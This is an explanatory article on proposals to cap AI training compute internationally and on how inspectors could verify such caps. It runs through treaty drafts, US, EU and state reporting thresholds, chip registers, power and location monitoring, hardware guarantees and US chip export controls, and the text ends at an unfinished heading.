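In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argued that checking finished models would be too late, because a model might gain dangerous abilities during training. They wanted one international laboratory to do all advanced AI research, with a moratorium on it everywhere else. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

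Cloud companies would enforce the moratorium by blocking any training run above a set size, on orders from member states. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. They believed enforcement would need no new monitoring within each country, since cloud companies already track the size of customers' runs for business reasons. Later, members would keep a directory of AI chips and stop exporting chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

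Relying on cloud companies made sense in 2023, when almost all AI developers worked with one. But it leaves out developers that own their clusters, such as SpaceX with Colossus 2. Regulators would have to oversee these developers mainly through the chip directory.

The consortium's laboratory would be among the most heavily guarded sites on Earth. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and researchers who revealed secrets could go to prison. The staff would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and build stronger ones only if that worked. All member countries would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. This sharing would give countries without an AI industry a reason to join.

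Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups. They also warned that if the laboratory found a way to get more ability out of a small model and the method leaked, it could make the largest models far more powerful. They did not address whether governments would agree to the plan. Yudkowsky had wanted a ban with no exception for governments, whereas this plan depends on exempting the laboratory. If the laboratory misjudged its models, few outsiders would know enough to notice.

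### The draft treaty for a compute cap

In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed combining the consortium with a worldwide compute cap, so that its researchers could work without racing anyone. Miotti then put the cap into legal language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists Wasil as a co-author of that text.

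The draft places its duties on states, which would regulate developers. Article II sets two compute limits. States would ban the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for military as well as civilian purposes. Developers and users of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute, and report suspected projects to the UN Security Council.

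Both limits are low. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak reaches the lower limit of 10²¹ FLOP in about 29 days, and a thousand of them reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ in the same time. The small model in the European Commission's worked example used 75 times the lower limit. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the upper limit, and GPT-4 about twenty times, by Epoch AI's estimate. Since Article II covers possession and use, any country that joined would have had to take GPT-4 out of service.

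Article I defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, although developers train mostly at 16 bits or fewer. Without a conversion rule, a developer could argue that most of its arithmetic didn't count.

Under Articles III and X, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. Miotti expected the limits to fall as algorithms improved. Article IV would have each state rehearse emergencies, such as stopping a run just before it crossed the limit or cutting off access to a dangerous model. Under Article V, states would declare the size and location of large concentrations of advanced chips. Outsiders would need to be able to check these sites and find undeclared ones, but the treaty leaves the rules for these checks to later talks.

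Article VI of the proposed treaty commits the parties only to negotiate in good faith on creating an agency that would verify compliance, adjust the limits and study how to control powerful AI. The agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. Under Article VII, the parties promise to share the benefits of safe AI. Article VIII creates a hotline between leaders and protects whistleblowers. Article IX commits the parties to negotiate an end to any AI arms race, much as the NPT commits its members to disarmament talks. Article XI lets states add rules of their own.

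Enforcement is the weakest part of the draft. Article XII leaves disputes to negotiation, and no article sets a penalty for breaking the ban. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, can each veto action by the Security Council. Baruch tried to solve the same problem for atomic weapons in 1946.

Article XIII would bring the treaty into force 60 days after a second country ratified it. The NPT required ratification by three named governments and forty others. Miotti's rule would let willing countries start early, but if neither of the first two had frontier developers, their ban would not stop any dangerous training. A member could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

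### Aguirre's limits on training and speed

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a six-month pause. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), he proposed capping the total compute used to train a neural network and the speed at which anyone runs it, since extra compute also improves the results of a finished model. He wanted to enforce these limits through the chips themselves.

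The 2023 essay left the final figures open but used 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second as examples. The first was roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. The second came from an estimate of how fast a model must run to keep up with human thought. According to leaked information, GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations to produce one token. At seven tokens a second, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which Aguirre expressed as a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶.

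Under the plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop all training above the cap. Within about a year, it would register every run larger than one-hundredth of the cap. Chip makers doing business in the United States would also have to build a permission system into their products. Any cluster fast enough to reach the speed limit would send usage data to a remote "custodian", possibly the manufacturer, and would stop computing unless the custodian regularly renewed its permission. Officials could then compare the custodian's totals with the register to find undeclared runs.

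The United States, China and other chipmaking countries would then negotiate an agreement and set up a UN agency. At first the agency would only receive the custodians' figures. Later the chips would report to it directly, and it could enforce the cap by refusing permission.

Aguirre considered this minimally intrusive because only a few large companies make the chips, and the custodian would learn how much computing took place without seeing the data or the model. But ten H100s can reach 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so the example speed limit would have required a great many small owners to get a custodian's permission to keep working. Aguirre later acknowledged that, within a country, the system would look a lot like nationalising computation.

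His 2025 revision raised the caps to 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model. Developers would report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, a speed that takes about 1,000 H100s. The revision also added licences that become stricter as systems become more capable, general and autonomous. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm those systems caused, even without proof of fault.

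The revision includes an unusually thorough method of counting compute. An accountant would start with a model's output and work backwards, adding up every computation that could have changed it. That includes preparing the data, all stages of training, and running any other AI model that contributed. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, then trains a smaller one on its answers with another 3 × 10²⁶. Each run is below the cap of 10²⁷, but the smaller model's total includes both runs and comes to 1.1 × 10²⁷, so it would be illegal. The method is difficult to apply because the accountant needs reliable records of every earlier model. It also excludes trial runs that people looked at and threw away, which make up much of the compute a company uses for research.

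### What the United States counted as a large cluster

By then, the United States already had reporting requirements tied to computing power. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of powerful models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

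Until the department set its own definitions, the reporting threshold was 10²⁶ training operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The cluster rule covered machines in a single data centre with network links of more than 100 gigabits per second and a combined theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second.

The networking condition separates hardware configured for training from an ordinary data centre of the same size, where most machines work on unrelated jobs. The order required the machines to be "transitively connected", meaning that each could reach every other through a chain of fast links, even if no cable joined them directly.

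An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, which gives the size of the smallest reportable cluster and the time it would need for a reportable training run:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 H100s

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

The same run takes about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of peak. The chips alone, at up to 700 watts each, would draw about 70 megawatts.

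The order didn't specify the numerical precision, so its threshold was ambiguous. At 8 bits, 50,000 H100s reach 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia also advertises peak speeds with "sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the peak speed by skipping some multiplications by zero, so on the broadest reading 25,000 chips would have been enough. A developer with a smaller cluster could reach 10²⁶ operations by training for longer, but it would then have had to report the model.

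Commerce sent a compulsory survey to developers on 26 January 2024 and proposed permanent rules that September (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any large cluster they planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. The proposal raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and excluded sparsity from the calculation. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so a company could no longer avoid reporting a cluster by splitting it between two nearby buildings joined by fast links. Violators risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*.

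The department expected the rules to cover between zero and 15 companies, which supports the claim that compute rules can leave nearly everyone unaffected. But a $10,000 fine would hardly have mattered to any of the companies covered.

None of these companies would have needed approval to train a model. The legal basis for the register was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department wanted to know whether the armed forces could rely on the models and whether the government should do more to encourage their development. The register could therefore have helped officials speed up AI development or slow it down.

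### Identity checks on cloud customers

A foreign developer can train a model on American chips by renting them from a cloud company instead of buying them. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The interim test covered only runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the reporting threshold, so a customer could avoid being reported by renting a slightly smaller cluster for longer.

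The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) announced the draft rule on 29 January. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. The order had called for resellers' records to include customers' names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses they logged in from.

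Providers would also have to check whether an account holder had a foreign beneficial owner, according to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. They would have to report training runs they knew about or had reason to know about, with civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply. Limits on chip exports apply when a chip crosses a border but not when someone rents it from abroad, and these checks would partly close that gap. They would not cover American customers or foreign companies with their own data centres.

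The draft rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy. The rule has a stronger legal basis than the reporting rules, because its identity checks also rest on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021.

### The laws that remained after the order

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised its quarterly reporting rules (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Developers and cluster owners no longer had a federal duty to report, but Trump's own 2021 order remained in place, so the government could still complete the identity checks.

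The European Union's AI Act went further than the American order in regulating developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can try to show that its model does not pose such a risk. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft.

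These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Act allowed the Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026. Developers need no permission to begin training, but the Commission can order a model off the European market. The threshold also affects how companies organise their safety work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the Act, depends on legal compute thresholds, unlike the company's older safety policy.

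California first tried to regulate both developers and cluster owners with SB 1047. The bill would have required anyone operating a cluster as large as those covered by Biden's order to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model, and to keep the ability to shut down those customers' computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law based on size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

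The state's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later and took effect on 1 January 2026. It regulates only developers, but still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan to manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

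New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed this clause and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

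The second column of the table below gives the number of H100s needed to reach each threshold in about 29 days if they run at 40% of their peak 16-bit throughput.

| Training compute | H100s for 29 days | Rule or proposal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1 | Miotti's treaty, lower limit | Developer must prove safeguards |
| 10²³ | 100 | Biden's order, biological models | Report |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | Hausenloy and colleagues; Miotti's treaty, upper limit | Ban |
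| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | EU AI Act | Notify, test and reduce risks |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | Aguirre's 2025 revision | Register |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | Biden's order | Report |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan, report incidents |
| 10²⁷ | 1,000,000 | Aguirre's 2025 revision | Ban |

The bans proposed in 2023 would have applied at a hundredth of the compute that triggered American reporting duties. Legislators set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department found that all or virtually all models in use had been trained with less. The following year, Grok 4 exceeded the threshold about fivefold, an early sign that fixed thresholds become outdated quickly.

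The state and European laws also leave out most of the hardware controls in the early plans. Under these laws, a developer can begin a training run of any size without a licence, and a company that owns 100,000 H100s but trains no frontier model does not have to declare them.

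## How inspectors could check chips and training runs

The American and European rules rely on developers to report their own compute. Ansari found that the United States, the European Union and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures. Self-reporting may be enough where a government can prosecute a company that lies. Rival governments would want stronger evidence, because a country that stopped training could fall behind one that secretly carried on.

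Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split verification into four checks. Inspectors have to establish that the computing jobs a company declares ran as described, that the rules allowed those jobs, that known clusters ran no other large jobs, and that nobody has a hidden cluster. A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so strong results on the other three do little to rule out cheating.

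### Shavit's scheme for training runs

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips keep a record of their own work, which inspectors would read on a random sample of them. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. Under the scheme, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally pause at random times and save a copy of those weights to the owner's storage. The random timing would keep the owner from preparing for the pauses. The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that identifies it. Anyone with the copy can recompute the hash, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The chip would keep the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trust.

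Inspectors could learn little from a fragment of a neural network alone. The developer would therefore have to keep a training transcript, containing the settings, the training data in the order used, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. Repeating a run with the same settings and data gives almost the same weights, so a true transcript should account for the fragment on the chip. Because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, inspectors would pick a few pairs of consecutive copies, rerun the training from the earlier one, and check whether the result is close to the later one. They would allow a small difference, since hardware noise makes an exact match unlikely.

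If inspectors accept a transcript as genuine, they can add up the compute, examine the data and test the finished model. The scheme could therefore enforce a compute cap, a ban on certain training data or a limit on what a model can do.

Inspectors also have to examine the chips themselves, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic protections, but most such attacks leave physical damage. The inspector would compare the chip's serial number with the register, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Owners who did not want foreigners in their data centres could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site.

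The training transcript is the weakest part. By 2023, researchers had found ways to fool early versions of the recomputation test, and a government might spend more on a convincing forgery than it spent on the training run. Shavit left designing a provably secure test as an open problem. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. In 2026, Ansari still listed the method among those with no working prototype.

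AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software. Shavit had no reliable way for the firmware to distinguish these jobs from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt until researchers found one.

### How many chips to inspect

The number of inspections depends on the share of chips that took part in the forbidden run:

chance of picking at least one = 1 − (1 − share)^sample size

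If 1% of the chips were used in a violation, each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not being one of them. The chance that a sample of 300 includes none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of picking at least one. This calculation assumes that every chip is on the register. If the offender used only unregistered chips, inspectors have no chance of picking one, however many registered chips they examine.

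A chip used in a violation must also contain evidence of it. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a copy about once every ten days, so a chip that worked on a run for thirty days has a 95% chance of holding at least one. Allowing for the chance that it holds none raises the required sample only slightly, from 299 to 314 chips. Copies from early in a run don't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before the limit. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs that reach twice the limit. Negotiators could offset this by having inspectors use a limit half as high.

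A sample of 300 works as well for ten million chips as for a hundred thousand, as long as 1% of the chips were used in a prohibited run. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so inspectors would need a larger sample to detect it. A government could also spread a run over several companies, so international inspectors would have to treat the world's chips as one pool. The table assumes a pool of 20 million chips, about the number shipped by late 2025, and treats them all as H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

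| Chips in the run | Compute in about 29 days | Share of the pool | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5% | 59 |
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 0.5% | 598 |
| 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 0.005% | 59,900 |

Policing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as many inspections as policing a limit of 10²⁶. Shavit calculated how many inspectors it would take to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within thirty days of its end. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine 232,000 of them a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, the agency would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

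### Counting chips and knowing where they are

A complete register would have to start at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, and Shavit suggested continuous video monitoring of their key machines. Finished wafers go to other plants for cutting and packaging. Each firm would sign for what it received, and if chips disappeared, the last holder would have to account for them. The final entry would link each chip's serial number to its owner, who would report any sale or loss.

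In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up such a chip register in less than a year. Filling it would be harder because millions of chips are already in use. They still prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because there are tens of thousands of data centres and most probably contain no AI chips.

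The simplest way for inspectors to keep the register accurate is to visit each declared site. They would count the chips, check a random sample of serial numbers, and install cameras to check that nobody removed or altered the hardware. None of this requires new technology. Inspections would cost less if countries moved their chips into a few large sites, which they could do without changing who owned or used them. The obstacle is political, since governments would have to let foreign inspectors into buildings that may hold their most valuable models.

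Remote location checks would require less access. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 1 millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and network equipment adds delays. A slow reply proves very little about the chip's location, since the chip could be far away or on a congested network. Landmarks therefore must be fairly near the data centres they are used to check.

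Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used this method to test where a rented cloud chip could be. One of the 169 measuring points that replied gave a physically impossible delay because its registered location was wrong. The researchers discarded it by looking for the location that fitted the most measurements.

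*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary form of location verification has worked on H100s and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version. Chip makers could add location verification through a software update, and legislators are considering it as a measure against smuggling. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The checks do not work while chips are in transit or storage.

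The secret key is the main weakness, because someone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a determined state, and thought better-protected chips were at least two years away. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The maker would record these before sale, and the landmark would measure them again at each check. Either kind of location check protects secrets well, since it reveals the chip's rough position and nothing about its work.

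### Learning what the chips compute

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can account for computing time the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium. They subtract the work they have confirmed from the total and check whether the rest is enough for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can't account for 5% of their time. Over thirty days, that is 360,000 chip-hours, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. Within two months, the unexplained time could hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about sixteen years, so a gap of this size is tolerable if the limit on training runs is high but not if it is low.

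Power meters can help inspectors because training and inference use electricity in different patterns. External meters also give readings that the chip's owner cannot edit, whereas the chip's own activity reports can be false. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested power measurement on one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The researchers clipped a sensor around the chip's power supply and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. Training was especially easy to recognise when the program was adjusting the model's weights.

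The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. An improved detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, each of which was new to it. It caught less than 99% under the fourth, and a government would have more time and money to find other disguises that work. A detector with 97% accuracy would also misclassify about 3,000 of every 100,000 recordings, so inspectors would need repeated readings before accusing anyone.

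Under a treaty, inspectors would have to monitor whole clusters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden in a declared inference service, as long as the chips trained in step with one another. Scher and Thiergart were sceptical of such methods because a state could accept less efficient training to make it harder to recognise. They suggested letting an inspector read the code once while recording the power use, then comparing later readings with that baseline.

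They were more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A site would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry the text that a chatbot sends and receives, but not the constant corrections that chips exchange in ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them by camera without seeing any code. The limit would hinder some legitimate work, such as generating video. It would also enforce a high compute cap better than a low one, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months but would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶.

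*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes recording what enters and leaves a data centre. A device on every outside cable would hash the traffic and give inspectors only the hashes. Inspectors would later choose hashes at random, and the owner would have to produce the original data in a secure facility, where a program would check that the declared work produced it. By the same sampling formula, if the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

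The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out through the monitored cables, but it would not stop the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Taps between individual chips would reveal much more, but Baker and colleagues warn that these would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced networking hardware.

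*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a more intrusive agreement, in which inspectors would check the code and data of training runs on monitored clusters for forbidden new methods. A developer might do secret research on a small hidden cluster but still want a large monitored one for the final training run, where inspectors could notice the forbidden methods. The drawback is that inspectors would read the information companies most want to keep secret.

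### Checks built into the hardware

Inspectors could also use security features built into the chips. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them run only approved control software, and some have Confidential Computing, which encrypts data so that only an approved program can read it. Together, these features could produce a signed certificate listing the code and data used to train a model. In principle, this would give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's work, because they would not have to infer it from cables or power use.

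Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a government. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, so fixing them could mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari says the H100's version is better suited to tests on one chip than to a training run on thousands.

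A proposed alternative is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed the idea for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case beside a small second processor that monitors its instructions and data. The second processor could count operations, compare the chip's memory with the declared job and decide which other chips it may exchange data with. Opening the case would erase the secret keys inside or permanently disable the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes versions that manufacturers would build into new chips and others that technicians could add to existing ones.

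The second processor can be slow and simple, which makes it easier for both sides to examine than an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, while building the same functions securely into AI chips might take three to five years. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe flexHEGs as conceptual. Funders granted $4.1 million for research on them in 2024.

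Negotiators would also have to decide which chips need the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves open whether to exempt chips for home computers and whether to allow any clusters without it.

FlexHEGs could also enforce a treaty through expiring digital licences, much like the permissions in Aguirre's plan. Few governments would accept another country being able to shut down their computing infrastructure, so some designs would require several governments to agree before a licence lapsed. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which the owner's country issues its own licences and inspectors only check that it has done so.

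### Protecting company and military secrets

Model weights and training code can be worth billions of dollars, and Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures they would be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. An inspection method that exposed them would be unacceptable, however well it detected cheating.

Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides accept and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives inspectors only hashes of the training transcript. It later loads the files themselves into the cluster, where a program checks that they match the hashes, recomputes parts of the run and reports whether the run passed. Baker and colleagues would have the inspectors supply and guard the machines, while the developer controls everything that leaves the room. This would make it hard for either side to fake the result or steal the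 model. Nobody has built a cluster that the United States and China would both trust.

A fixed computer program can run only the checks its designers planned. Human inspectors could follow up on something odd, but they would remember what they learned. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspections, since the two sides could erase the systems' memory afterwards. Both governments would have to trust the same AI system.

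The monitoring equipment is itself a risk, because a power meter or network tap could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues want both sides to use the same simple, published design, and would let the owner take apart a random sample of the devices. Cankaya and colleagues solve part of the problem with a passive optical splitter on the cable to the inspectors. It gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner can confirm that it consists only of the expected hashes.

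Declaring chip locations is less sensitive, although it could help an enemy choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Looking for undeclared sites

All the methods so far work only on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider detecting hidden sites the part of verification most likely to fail as compute limits get lower. If a treaty tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search only once, for the chips that countries already had when they joined.

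Satellites can find the largest sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

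Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt limit mainly on an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with 1,000 H100s, well below that size, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so satellites alone could not enforce a 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

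Electricity records are also an unreliable way to identify data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power day and night too. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts range from 335 to 1,325, few enough for inspectors to visit. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as the smallest of these.

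These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to keep secret. They give only a rough upper bound, based on the million or so chips with no known owner. A more complete register would lower that bound, which is a good reason to start one before any treaty exists.

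### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

A secret project also needs people, any of whom might report it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors, and Google's on its Gemini models credited 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%. With only 20 people, it would be about 18%. Real chances are not independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely.

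Baker and colleagues would make violations more likely to be caught by letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer had declared. Staff would also meet inspectors regularly in person, and those who reported violations could stay anonymous and receive a reward. Inspectors could interview staff and compare their accounts, using an agreed list of questions to protect unrelated secrets. These programmes need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state. They will also become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people need to know about a project.

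Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspections. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has reasons to expose the other. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, which makes its evidence harder for other countries to check.

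### What an agreement could use now

The readiness estimates below draw mainly on Ansari, Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, updated with the experiments of 2026.

| Method | Readiness | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and factory monitoring | Could start within a year | Who owns each chip and where it should be |
| Site visits and cameras | Works today | Number of chips and layout of the site |
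| Location by signal delay | Prototype; secure version needs years | Rough position |
| Power monitoring | Works in experiments; unproven against a state | Type of work |
| Limits on links between chips | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | How the chips connect |
| Weight snapshots and recomputation | Needs years of research | Hashes and a pass or fail |
| Hashing of network traffic | Design only | Hashes and a pass or fail |
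| FlexHEGs | Proposed; needs years of engineering | Answers to agreed questions |
| Satellites | Work above about 10 megawatts | Outside of the building |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available today; reliability unknown | Answers within an agreed scope |

The methods that reveal the least about a developer's work mostly need the most engineering. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to reach enough chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could often make up for missing technology by granting more access, such as letting inspectors into their data centres.

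Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could also switch off any chips whose work inspectors could not check. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort. It is easy to verify because idle chips draw almost no power, but it would shut down hospitals' and companies' AI services along with any forbidden training. How much ordinary AI use a treaty could allow therefore depends largely on how well inspectors can check what chips are doing.

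## Export controls as a test of tracking chips

No treaty has yet used these inspection methods. The closest real test of controlling who buys AI hardware is the export controls that the United States placed on AI chips in October 2022 and has revised many times since. Export controls are national rules restricting the sale of listed goods to foreign buyers. The US government wants these controls to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute for frontier models. To enforce them, officials have to decide which chips to cover and who may own them, and find out where the chips went after the sale, as anyone running an international register would also have to do.

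### What the rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, gives each chip a score called total processing performance:

total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Its speed doubles at 8 bits, so its score is the same at either precision. This avoids the ambiguity about precision in Biden's threshold for large clusters.

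The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon sold versions in China with slower connections, which made them legal. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a second measure, performance density:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Without the density threshold, a buyer could get the same computing power from more small chips, each below the performance limit. The strictest controls now apply to data-centre chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers those that score at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

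Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370 with a density of about 2.9, just under the lower tier. It also had large, fast memory, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a finished model generates text. In April 2025 the US government made Nvidia apply for a licence to sell it. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If a treaty defined controlled chips by their hardware, designers would probably build chips just below the limit, so negotiators would need a quick way to change the definition.

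### Who needs a licence

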